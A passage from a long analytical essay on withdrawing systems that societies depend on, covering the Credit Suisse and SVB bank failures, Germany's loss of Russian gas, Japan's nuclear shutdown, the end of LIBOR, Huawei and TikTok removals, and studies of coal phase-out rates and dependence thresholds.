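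Resolution plans are meant to reduce the time all this takes. A bank must work out in advance which of its companies perform which services, and be able to value its assets at short notice. Regulators in the countries where it operates agree who will do what. The plan must also cover shared services, because the buyer of one part of a bank may depend on computers that belong to another part. Under a transitional services agreement, the seller keeps running those systems for the buyer for a set period. TSB rented Lloyds's systems under such an arrangement until its badly handled move to new ones in 2018. SVB's British subsidiary relied on its American parent for technology, so the Bank of England had to coordinate with the FDIC to keep the subsidiary running during its sale.

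### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a global systemically important bank with a detailed resolution plan and more than CHF 50 billion of debt that the authorities could convert into equity. In October 2022 it survived a run of up to CHF 15 billion a day without help from the central bank. A second run began in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. On Wednesday 15 March 2023, the Swiss National Bank and the regulator, FINMA, said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

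FINMA had been preparing for a failure since the previous summer. It had discussed its draft orders with foreign regulators and cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution to five days. That would still have been too slow if it had started on the Wednesday, but by Sunday the resolution was ready. Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders and converted all the special debt into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets and access to a CHF 100 billion government-backed credit line.

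The Swiss authorities arranged a merger with UBS instead, and passed an emergency decree that removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on it. UBS paid CHF 3 billion in its own shares, and the government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. FINMA also cancelled about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, so the bondholders lost everything while the shareholders got something, although shareholders normally lose everything first. Credit Suisse had repaid its government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the government's guarantee against losses in August.

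The authorities gave several reasons for their choice. Markets were already nervous after the US failures, and losses on so much debt might have alarmed investors in other banks. They also doubted that customers would return to Credit Suisse even with its new capital. American investors held many of the bonds, and staff at the US securities regulator thought the necessary disclosures would be difficult to prepare over a weekend. BusinessLive (2023) reported that Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank.

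The Financial Stability Board nevertheless concluded that Credit Suisse could have been put into resolution. It found no remaining material obstacles, and the foreign regulators involved said they had been ready to support it. Large investors the Board interviewed had expected the bank to go into resolution. A Swiss expert group interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions, and most of those interviewed thought the risk of a wider financial crisis was considerably smaller than the Swiss National Bank and finance ministry believed.

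The Board helped to design the system it was judging, and its members include the authorities that took part. Foreign regulators who were confident in a bail-in would not have taken most of the blame if it had gone wrong. Better evidence comes from FINMA, which says it would have ordered the bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. If so, the authorities could have let Credit Suisse fail but chose a sale because they thought it was safer. Nobody can know whether depositors would have trusted the reopened bank.

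### Whether the reforms have worked

Supporters can point out that large banks now hold more capital than in 2008, and debt that can absorb losses. The Financial Stability Board found in its 2021 evaluation that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs, though gaps remained. In 2023 the shareholders of the failed US banks lost their investments, and other banks paid for the deposit guarantees. GAO found that the guarantees had probably prevented further instability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025).

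Sceptics reply that no country has ever imposed losses on a G-SIB's bondholders through a bail-in under a system meant to let big banks fail. Switzerland came closest with Credit Suisse, but its government chose a different solution. Officials protected uninsured depositors even at SVB, which was not a G-SIB. GAO warns that protecting all deposits may lead banks and their customers to expect the same next time and take less care.

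The sceptics are right that the reforms remain untested where they matter most, in the bail-in of a global bank. Preparation gave the Swiss the means to let such a bank fail, but only an actual bail-in can show how markets would react. Finance ministers would each rather another country went first, much as each firm in Farrell and Saloner's model waits for another to move.

Rules have changed in different directions since 2023. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Banking Insights* (2026) says the United States is leading an easing of bank regulation. Congress has required regulators to report to it on how they supervised any bank that fails, and has expanded GAO's reviews of failures. A 2025 UK law lets the Bank of England use money from the banking industry to recapitalise small failing banks, which would help with a case like SVB's British subsidiary. Also in 2025, the Swiss government proposed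 making UBS hold much more capital against its foreign subsidiaries.

Selling a failed bank to a bigger one keeps its services running but can make the next failure harder to handle. JPMorgan Chase, already the highest-ranked G-SIB, grew by taking over First Republic. UBS is now the only Swiss G-SIB. If it fails, there will be no Swiss bank of similar size to buy it, and the authorities may have to attempt the bail-in they avoided in 2023.

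## Entrenched systems that were withdrawn

Most of the systems described so far are still in use, but in other cases people have lost or given up something they relied on heavily. Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022 and Japan lost its nuclear power after 2011, both with little warning. Regulators spent seven years ending LIBOR, and Britain and the United States have spent nearly as long removing Huawei equipment from their phone networks. Congress passed a law against TikTok, but the president chose not to enforce it.

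### Germany without Russian gas

Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Gas supplied over a quarter of the country's energy, mostly to heat homes and run factories. Ships could bring oil and coal from elsewhere, but Germany's gas came by pipeline, and the country had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled so that ships can carry it.

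Less than two weeks into the war, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated the cost to Germany of losing all Russian energy at once. Russia had supplied 55% of Germany's gas, and the paper assumed that new imports could replace only 5 of those 55 percentage points within a year. Switching power stations to coal could free up almost 20 more. Homes, offices and factories would then have to manage with 30% less gas. The estimated loss was well below 1% of GDP in a detailed model of trade between industries and 2.2% in a simpler, more pessimistic model. The paper's final range was 0.5% to 3%, provided that the government and the central bank prevented a wider fall in spending.

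Industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, then head of the chemicals company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to "destroy our entire economy". *The Power of Substitution*, a retrospective by two of the forecasters and a colleague (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), lists studies paid for by trade unions and business associations that predicted losses of 6% to 12% of GDP. Germany's central bank, which had no such sponsor, predicted 5.1%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible, and his government kept buying Russian gas.

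The forecasts differed mainly over how easily people could do without gas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% rise in the price of gas relative to other inputs leads firms to use about 1% less gas relative to those inputs. At zero they can't adapt at all, and losing a fifth of the gas means losing a fifth of output. In the simplest model that Moll and colleagues describe, gas accounts for 1% of the cost of national output. Output, as a share of its former level, is then:

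[0.01 × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here g is the share of the gas that remains and σ is the elasticity. The table shows how much output the economy loses.

| Gas lost | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.05 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 55% | 43% | 26% | 0.8% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise that when the economy loses 20% of its gas, an elasticity of 0.05 cuts the damage from 20% of output to 2.7%. But the forecasts depended heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knew precisely. By the same formula, if the economy loses 30% of its gas, output falls by 2.3% at the elasticity of 0.1 that Bachmann and colleagues used, and by 11% at 0.05, which is close to the most alarming predictions. Bachmann and colleagues had the better evidence, because earlier studies had found elasticities of 0.2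 to 0.4 for households and up to 0.5 for industrial heat. However, adaptation could protect the economy only if other suppliers covered much of the shortfall. If Germany had found no other gas, output would have fallen by about a quarter even at an elasticity of 0.1.

The gap cost formula assumes an elasticity of zero, since it makes the loss proportional to the shortfall. It therefore overstates the loss from a withdrawal where people can economise.

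Russia then cut off the gas itself. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline, to 40% of capacity in June 2022 and later to about 20%, then stopped it at the end of August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

Extra gas from other countries replaced about 33% of Germany's former consumption. Norway supplied almost half of this, and much of the rest arrived as LNG through terminals in neighbouring countries. Germany hurried to build its own terminals, but the first did not open until 17 December, and they contributed just 3 of the 33 percentage points. Germany also used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. BASF, whose chief executive had warned of ruin, made much less ammonia in Germany and imported it instead, including from its own plant in the United States.

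The German economy still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output fell by up to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass. The losses didn't spread through the rest of industry that winter, because firms could import the products that German factories had stopped making.

Government policy helped by preserving the incentive to save gas. Suppose a household used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising its bill from €500 to €2,500. The German scheme paid the difference between the new price and 12 cents on 80% of the household's former use, or €1,040. The payment was the same however much gas the household burned, so each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut its bill by 25 cents. A price cap of 12 cents would have reduced that saving to 12 cents. Hassan (2023), in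 *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecasts proved correct, but considers good policy essential because the models assume that governments leave such incentives in place.

Moll and colleagues argue that Germany could have managed an embargo on Russian gas in April 2022. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August and ended the winter with about 160 in storage. Without those imports, its stores would have been about a quarter full at the end of the winter. They also calculate that mild weather accounted for less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022. By their own figures, however, a year as cold as 2021 would have used another 61 terawatt-hours, nearly all the gas left after an April embargo. People would probably have saved more if they had seen the stores emptying. Even so, officials had more reason to hesitate in March 2022 than one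 would conclude from the final figures.

The officials also got much of their advice from companies that had bet on Russian gas. Moll and colleagues point out that these companies had an interest in exaggerating how much Germany needed it. Some managers may have been sincere, since a manager who sees no substitute for gas in his own plant can easily overlook that his customers could buy the same product from another country.

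### The costs that lasted

The retrospective and the most detailed criticism of it both come mainly from people defending their own forecasts. In *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, Krebs (2022) predicted a baseline loss of 3.2% to 8% of GDP if an embargo began that May. Two years later, in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, Krebs and Weber (2024) compared actual GDP with what Germany's main economic institutes had forecast in spring 2022. They put the one-year loss at 4.1%, comparable to the losses in the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis.

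They are right that growth figures alone understate the loss, because forecasters had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic. But the 4.1% appears to be the gap at the end of the year. If the gap opened steadily over four quarters, the average loss for the year was about 2.6%, within the range Bachmann and colleagues gave. The 4.1% also includes every other effect of the war and of the government's response to it.

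More troublingly, Krebs and Weber report that German wages, adjusted for inflation, fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. They also argue that the German state did more than the market to replace the missing gas, because it was willing to buy at any price. Europe paid far more for LNG to attract cargoes that would have gone elsewhere. Pakistan and Bangladesh struggled to pay such prices and had to cut power to customers, so part of the burden of Europe's adjustment fell on people outside Europe.

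Germany's energy-intensive industries haven't recovered. They produced 15.2% less in March 2026 than in February 2022 and employed 53,200 fewer people, according to *Energieintensive Industriezweige mit Produktionsrückgang um 15,2 %*, a release from Destatis, the national statistics office. Output was down 18.1% in chemicals and 25% in glass, ceramics and building materials. Industry as a whole, which had held up in the first winter, was down 9.5%.

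Expensive energy is only one of the causes. Clean Energy Wire's *German industry used less energy in 2025 amid high prices* (2026) also mentions weak global demand, Chinese competition, US tariffs and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Bachmann and colleagues were roughly right about the first year, which is all they tried to forecast. Germany replaced the missing gas within months, but gas still costs more than it did before, and some factories had depended on the low price.

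### Japan's nuclear shutdown

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Nuclear power then supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity but only 13% of its total energy. Within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped. Most stopped for regular mandatory inspections rather than under a single order, and national and local authorities wouldn't let them restart.

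Japan had a fallback that Germany lacked. Bachmann and colleagues note that Japan had already built more capacity for importing LNG than it needed, so it faced no physical limit on replacing nuclear power with gas. Utilities also restarted old oil-fired power stations. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large customers around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15%.

In 2012 Japan's government projected that the region around Osaka would fall about 15% short of peak electricity demand without nuclear power, and it allowed two reactors there to restart. After they stopped again in September 2013, Japan ran for almost two years without nuclear power and avoided widespread blackouts.

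Customers paid for the replacement of nuclear power through higher electricity prices, which rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). The Japanese government estimated the extra cost of fuel at about ¥3.6 trillion (about $36 billion) in the 2013 fiscal year.

Higher energy prices may also have caused deaths. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less energy as prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. Extending the estimate to the whole country, the paper concluded that higher prices had probably killed more people in four years than the accident had. It attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and projected another 130 from radiation.

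This is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing other reactors could only prevent another accident, not save people who had already died in the evacuation. If higher prices caused about 1,360 deaths every four years, the shutdown saved lives only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every four years. That is very unlikely, so on these figures the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented, even before counting any harm from burning more fossil fuel. The figures are less certain than the reasoning, because they extend a partial sample to all of Japan. The version published in 2021, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the extra deaths in cold weather, but its abstract no longer compares them with deaths from the accident.

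The authorities could close so many reactors partly because they didn't have to decide whether to close them for good. Operators kept many of them in working order, and the first to pass new safety rules restarted in 2015. By early 2026, about fifteen of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted. This fits Dixit's model of exit, in which people leave sooner when they can come back.

### The end of LIBOR

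LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates that lenders used as a base for the rates they charged. A company might borrow at "three-month LIBOR plus 2%", so its interest rose and fell with LIBOR. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow from one another, and an administrator averaged the answers. There were 35 versions, one for each combination of five currencies and seven loan periods. According to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once referred to it.

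Investigators revealed in 2012 that traders at several banks had manipulated the banks' LIBOR submissions. A deeper problem was that banks had largely stopped making the loans whose interest rates LIBOR was supposed to measure. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that for one version of LIBOR the banks had made only fifteen suitable loans in all of 2016. The banks were mostly guessing the rate and were uncomfortable doing so.

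Bailey announced that after 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to take part in the LIBOR panels. The panels had lasted only because the FCA wanted them to, so he didn't need to ban LIBOR. His announcement gave the industry four and a half years to prepare.

#### Replacement rates

Central banks and industry groups chose new benchmarks based on large numbers of real transactions. For dollars, they chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. Sterling contracts moved to SONIA, a rate for unsecured overnight loans.

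SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because the lender takes less risk. To avoid handing a gain to every borrower, the industry added a fixed amount equal to the median difference between the two rates over five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, that was 0.26161 percentage points. A company with a $10 million loan at LIBOR plus 2% would now pay SOFR plus about 2.26%. Without the adjustment, its lender would have lost about $26,000 a year.

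#### Contracts that nobody had planned to change

Many contracts had a fallback clause for days when LIBOR wasn't published. Typically, the parties had to ask a few banks for quotes and, if that failed, use the last published rate. This worked for a missing day, but if LIBOR ended, it would turn a variable rate into a fixed one. Suppose dollar LIBOR had stopped at the end of 2021, when the three-month rate was about 0.2%. By mid-2023 market rates were above 5%, and the lender on a $10 million loan would have been losing nearly half a million dollars a year.

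The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, dealt with this by publishing a protocol in 2020 with a new fallback clause. Signing the protocol changed all of a firm's relevant contracts with every other signatory, so firms didn't have to negotiate thousands of contracts one by one. FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* reports that the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives, converted their own contracts, and that most of the remaining dollar derivatives moved to the new rates under ISDA's clause.

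Legislators dealt with contracts that the parties couldn't easily amend, such as bonds with thousands of holders. New York in 2021 and Congress in 2022 passed laws that substituted a rate based on SOFR where a contract had no workable fallback. Britain gave the FCA a power that it used to make LIBOR's administrator temporarily publish a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated from a replacement rate plus a fixed adjustment, which old contracts could go on using.

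The bank panels for sterling, yen, euros and Swiss francs ended in 2021 as planned. The dollar panel, on which far more contracts depended, continued until June 2023. FX News Group's *FCA to require IBA to publish 3-month synthetic sterling LIBOR setting* gives the end of 2022 as the date for the last synthetic yen rates and March 2024 for sterling. The synthetic dollar rates lasted until 30 September 2024. A month earlier, the FCA had warned firms in *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024) that it wouldn't use its powers to extend them again.

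The last LIBOR rates ended without serious disruption, seven years after Bailey's speech. Banks spent heavily on lawyers and new software, but no regulator appears to have published the total cost. Lenders also lost a benchmark that tended to rise when their own borrowing costs did, so they now bear more of the risk that those costs will rise.

Some kinds of lending had depended almost entirely on LIBOR. The FCA could still end it because the replacement was working before the old rate stopped, leaving almost no gap. The FCA also controlled LIBOR's administrator, so one regulator could set the changeover date for the whole world, much as the ARPANET's managers did for their network in 1983.

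### Huawei equipment in Britain and the United States

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied about a third of the equipment in Britain's 4G mobile networks. In January 2020 the British government decided to keep it out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. That May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded they could no longer vouch for its future products. In July the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

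Ericsson and Nokia sold similar equipment, so the difficulty was the time needed to install it. Shortly before the decision, BT's chief executive, Philip Jansen, had warned that removing Huawei from all British telecoms would take at least ten years. Engineers had to visit thousands of masts, and hurrying the work could cause outages. The seven-year deadline, which covered only 5G, let companies replace much of the equipment when they would have upgraded it anyway. BT said it could comply for the £500 million it had already expected to spend on meeting the 35% limit. The government predicted that 5G would be delayed nationwide by two to three years, at a cost of up to £2 billion.

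The government later gave phone companies until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, the central systems that identify users and route their traffic. BT missed that deadline for some older services. The 2027 deadline for 5G still stands, so the final cost isn't known.

The United States had far less Huawei equipment, but most of it belonged to small rural phone companies that had chosen it because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress ordered its removal and promised to reimburse the companies. They first estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the companies then applied for $5.6 billion. The Federal Communications Commission approved about $4.98 billion of this, so it could pay each company only about 40% of its approved costs.

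Work slowed, and some companies warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Where no other company offered a signal, residents would have lost service, including emergency calls. The old equipment therefore stayed in use while the companies waited for money. In December 2024, Congress covered the shortfall of roughly $3 billion by letting the Commission borrow against a future sale of radio frequencies. Many companies were still replacing equipment in 2025 under extended deadlines, and neither country had finished by the start of 2026.

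### TikTok and the option nobody used

TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, said it had 170 million users in the United States. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched, so in April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for supporting the app.

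TikTok's viewers had good alternatives, since Instagram and YouTube also offered short videos. Some creators and small shops had more to lose because they couldn't take their followers with them. India had already shown that a country could do without the app. It banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there, and many of them moved to Instagram and YouTube. The ban was still in force five years later.

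The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the American law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline the next evening and returned about half a day later, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He had tried to ban the app in 2020, but by 2024 he was using it to campaign and credited it with helping him win young voters. Public support for a ban also fell, from 50% in March 2023 to 34% two years later, according to Pew Research Center polls.

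Trump postponed enforcement five times. ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. Its American app now belongs to a joint venture in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, below the law's 20% limit, and licenses its recommendation software to the venture. Some members of Congress questioned whether this arrangement gives ByteDance more influence than the law allows.

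The law had always allowed a sale, so it achieved part of its purpose. But the deadline meant little once the president showed that he wouldn't let the app disappear. Most users depended little on TikTok and could replace it quickly, and the law was clear. The United States still lost the option to withdraw TikTok because its users were voters and the president thought he would gain more by keeping the app.

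### Predicted and actual costs

Among the withdrawals that went ahead, the predictions were wrong in both directions.

| Withdrawal | Who decided | Time taken | Predicted cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas in Germany | Russia | About 3 months from the first large cut | 0.5–3% of GDP (Bachmann and colleagues); 6–12% (union and business studies) | GDP about 4% below forecast after a year; heavy industry still 15% down in 2026 |
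| Nuclear power in Japan | National and local authorities | 14 months | Power shortages | No widespread blackouts; much higher fuel bills and probably extra deaths |
| LIBOR | FCA | 7 years | Frozen interest rates and lawsuits | No serious disruption; total cost unknown |
| Huawei in UK 5G | UK government | 7 years planned | Up to £2 billion | Unfinished |
| Huawei in the US | Congress | Over 5 years so far | About $1.8 billion | About $5 billion approved; unfinished |

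People tended to overestimate the chance of a breakdown. German industry didn't collapse, Japan kept its electricity supply running, and LIBOR contracts kept paying interest. Those who warned of disaster had usually assumed that nothing else would change. But users had strong reasons to find substitutes once they had no choice, and they found some that nobody had planned for.

The American phone companies made the opposite mistake. They knew replacement equipment existed but underestimated the cost of buying and installing it. Such estimates are often too low, as banks and government agencies have found when replacing old software.

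Some of the apparent savings came from shifting losses to other people or later years. Germany's low first-year loss leaves out the Pakistani and Bangladeshi customers who lost power and the factory workers who later lost their jobs. Japan avoided blackouts by charging more for electricity, which did the most harm to people who couldn't afford to heat their homes. An official who looks only at first-year national output will miss these losses.

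In all these withdrawals, the main substitutes already existed, or existing firms knew how to make them. Norway was already producing gas, and Japan had idle power stations. Regulators had usable alternative rates before they closed the LIBOR panels, and Ericsson and Nokia were already selling phone equipment. Germany had to build new LNG terminals after the crisis began, and they contributed little in the first winter.

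## What the cases show about thresholds when compared

The case histories explain why officials kept or removed particular technologies, but finding a threshold takes many cases measured in the same way. Energy researchers have come closest to this because national statistics record how much electricity each fuel produces every year.

### Falling use of coal, oil and gas

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, looked for decades between 1960 and 2018 in which countries cut their use of a fossil fuel to generate electricity. They covered 105 countries and left out any that used less than 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly Costa Rica's level, because closing one power station there could look like a national transition. They averaged the figures over three years to smooth out brief dips, then took each country's steepest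 ten-year falls. They measured the speed of each fall as follows:

decline = fall in the fuel's yearly output ÷ average of total electricity supply at the start and end of the decade

Suppose coal supplies 50 of a country's 100 TWh of electricity, and ten years later it supplies 20 of 110. Dividing the fall of 30 TWh by the average total supply of 105 TWh gives a decline of about 29%. If a fuel supplied only 5% of the electricity and its output then halved, the decline would be about 2.5%. The measure therefore roughly tracks how much the country reduced its dependence on the fuel.

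The search found 245 declines, of which 147 were faster than 5% a decade, counting recent government pledges to give up coal. The most detailed analysis covers 43 declines in systems larger than 100 TWh, about the size of the Netherlands' system. Declines were much slower in larger systems.

| Yearly electricity supply | Fastest declines in a decade |
|---|---|
| Under 50 TWh | Over 30%, in ten cases |
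| 100 to 1,000 TWh | Under 25% in almost every case; 30% for British coal, 2007–2017 |
| Over 1,000 TWh | Rarely over 10%; 19% for US coal, 2008–2018 |
| OECD countries together (close to 10,000 TWh) | 11% for coal, 2008–2018 |
| World | 5% for oil, 1977–1987 |

Vinichenko and colleagues tested whether the fastest declines in a fuel's use occurred in small countries only because there are more small countries, and concluded that this doesn't fully explain it. A large system contains many kinds of power station and many political interests, so whatever pushes a fuel out of one region seldom affects the whole system at once. Growing demand also slows a decline, because new plants have to cover the growth before they can replace existing ones.

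At Britain's pace, phasing out a fuel that supplied 60% of a country's electricity would take 20 years. Even that pace followed long preparation. Britain had begun weakening its coal industry in the 1980s, and by 2007 its coal plants were 35 years old on average.

Japan's nuclear shutdown was far faster, though the dataset, which covers only fossil fuels, omits it. Nuclear power supplied 31.3% of Japan's electricity in February 2011 (Japan for Sustainability, 2013). That share fell to zero when the last reactor stopped on 5 May 2012 (Quintana, 2012, *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?*). Japan gave up about the same share of its supply in 14 months as Britain had in ten years.

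Past rates of decline are a poor guide to what a country could do in an emergency. *Historical transitions in national power generation* argues from precedent that the pledged timetables are close to the fastest that most of the largest coal users could achieve. But *Multi-level emission impacts of electrification and coal pathways in China's netzero transition* (2023) warns that other countries' rates could be too conservative a guide for China. Japan's experience supports this warning, at least for countries with spare power stations.

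In most of the large declines, another energy source replaced the declining fuel. After the oil crises of the 1970s, governments that were worried about imports switched from oil to coal or nuclear power. Later, gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. Falling demand was the main cause only in former Soviet countries, whose economies had collapsed.

The dataset has two weaknesses as evidence about withdrawal. First, it records declines whether or not anybody ordered them. For example, Evans (2026) reports in *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other US president* that US coal capacity has fallen further under Donald Trump than under any other president, although his administration wants to revive coal. Second, the main analysis excludes 97 declines in which the fuel regained its old level within ten years, some of which may have been failed attempts to abandon the fuel.

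### Which countries promise to give up coal

A study of thresholds needs to include countries that kept a technology as well as those that abandoned it. Vinichenko et al. (2023), in *Phasing out coal for 2 °C target requires worldwide replication*, did this for 68 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal in 2016. They used logistic regression to find what predicted membership in the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out coal power that lacks carbon capture.

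Countries were more likely to join the alliance if coal supplied a small share of their electricity and if they scored well on an index of how well the government functions, which covers matters such as transparency and checks on corruption. *Prospects for powering past coal*, an earlier study of the alliance by Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, explains that such countries face lower costs and can bear them more easily.

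The regression also gives a line along which a country has an even chance of being a member, which is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a rollback threshold. In 2018, 15 countries fell on the side where membership was likely. By 2022 the line had moved far enough to include another 16, and changes within the countries explained little of the shift. A level of coal use that made a promise unlikely in 2018 no longer did so in 2022.

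Promising to close coal plants years from now is easier than deciding to close them today. When Russian gas ran short in 2022, at least 11 European countries considered delaying or reversing their plans to give up coal, because coal plants were part of their backup for gas. But many promises have led to closures or followed them. Ember's *Coal generation in OECD countries falls* (2024) reports that 11 of the 38 OECD countries have closed all their coal plants, and three others never had any.

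Governments can also pay to reduce resistance. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues) reports that more than half of the countries that pledged to phase out coal have policies to compensate those who lose out, at a total cost of over $200 billion. Countries with more ambitious pledges pay more. The threshold therefore depends partly on how much a government is willing to spend.

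### Technologies abandoned before anyone relied on them

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that governments delayed or gave up. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and Project West Ford, which had put about half a billion copper needles into orbit to support radio communications. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

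These decisions could be difficult, but hardly any of them interrupted a service. When nobody yet depended on a technology, as with nuclear-powered aircraft, the gap cost was zero, and governments gave up only the money already spent and whatever benefits the technology might have brought. Among Maas's examples, only firearms in Tokugawa Japan and early American electric cars clearly had many users. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a project had a long way to go and no profitable uses along the way, a stage that a technology in mass use has already passed.

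His survey is better evidence about the early side of Collingridge's dilemma. It shows that governments sometimes stop a promising technology while stopping is easy, but not how dependent on it they would have to be before they refused to stop it.

### Ten cases side by side

No dataset appears to record dependence and replacement time across different kinds of technology. Greene, Gidden and colleagues have a large dataset on how quickly countries adopt technologies, but it doesn't show how hard those technologies are to remove. In *Phase-out*, Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 papers and found over 120 proposed or actual targets for removal, from lead to battery cages for hens. They also found that researchers strongly favour well-known targets and studies of single cases.

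The table below compares ten cases. Entries marked "est." are rough judgements from the case histories. Every entry for tolerable interruption is an estimate, because no agreed measurement of it exists.

| Case | Dependence | Fallback at the time | Replacement time | Tolerable interruption | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS master file | Nearly all individual tax accounts (est.) | Nothing able to do the whole job | Years | Weeks (est.) | IRS | Still in use |
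| IPv4 | At least half of internet users | IPv6, for those who have it | Nearly 20 years at the present pace (est.) | Hours (est.) | Nobody | Still in use |
| ARPANET's old protocol, 1983 | About two-thirds of hosts (est.) | TCP/IP and temporary exemptions | Days to months | Days to weeks (est.) | US Defense Department | Ended |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | No usable figure | No buyer | Months (est.) | Days (est.) | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Bankruptcy |
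| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | About 1% of US bank assets (est.) | Insurance up to $250,000 per depositor; no buyer yet | A week for part of the uninsured money, longer for the rest | Days (est.) | FDIC, Federal Reserve and Treasury | Bank closed, but depositors kept all their money |
| Russian gas in Germany, 2022 | 55% of gas | Other suppliers, stored gas and savings | Months | Days in winter (est.) | Russia | Supply ended; lasting losses in heavy industry |
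| Nuclear power in Japan, 2011–2012 | About 30% of electricity | Spare gas and oil plants, and savings | Days to months (est.) | Hours (est.) | National and local authorities | All reactors stopped; some restarted later |
| LIBOR | Nearly all of some kinds of lending (est.) | New benchmark rates | Years in 2017; almost none at the end | Days (est.) | FCA | Ended |
| Huawei in rural US networks | Nearly all of some local networks (est.) | None where no other company had a signal | Over 5 years | Hours (est.) | Congress | Removal under way |
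| TikTok in the US | Low for most viewers (est.) | Instagram and YouTube | Days (est.) | Weeks (est.) | Congress, then the president | Stayed, under new ownership |

### A fixed level of dependence

The cases show no single percentage of dependence beyond which nobody withdraws a technology. Officials protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had about 1% of the country's bank assets, so the limit would have to be below 1%. But the FCA ended LIBOR, a benchmark on which some kinds of lending relied almost entirely, so the limit would also have to be close to 100%. The ARPANET's managers likewise cut off a protocol that most of their hosts still needed.

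Japan gave up nuclear plants that supplied 30% of its electricity, a share about thirty times SVB's share of bank assets. It could do so because other power stations could supply the same electricity, though at a higher price. The US Energy Information Administration reports that fossil fuels supplied 90% of Japan's electricity in 2012, up from about 63% just before the accident. Utilities restarted old oil-fired plants, which raised oil's share by six percentage points to 14%, according to Energy Monitor's *Japan’s Energy Struggles a Decade After Fukushima*. The article also reports that the abrupt shutdowns led to rolling blackouts, so the fallback took time to work.

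A company with its money at SVB had no such substitute, because another bank couldn't give it the cash stuck there. If that was all the cash the company had, it was 100% dependent on SVB. The 1% figure is relative to the assets of all American banks, most of which were no help to SVB's customers.

SVB's failure also threatened people who had never dealt with it. Good Morning America quoted Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying that distress at one firm can spread "even if the firm is not extremely large". Measuring only the share of a function that a technology performs misses this kind of harm. Nothing similar happened in Japan, where closing one reactor didn't lead customers to stop using electricity from the others.

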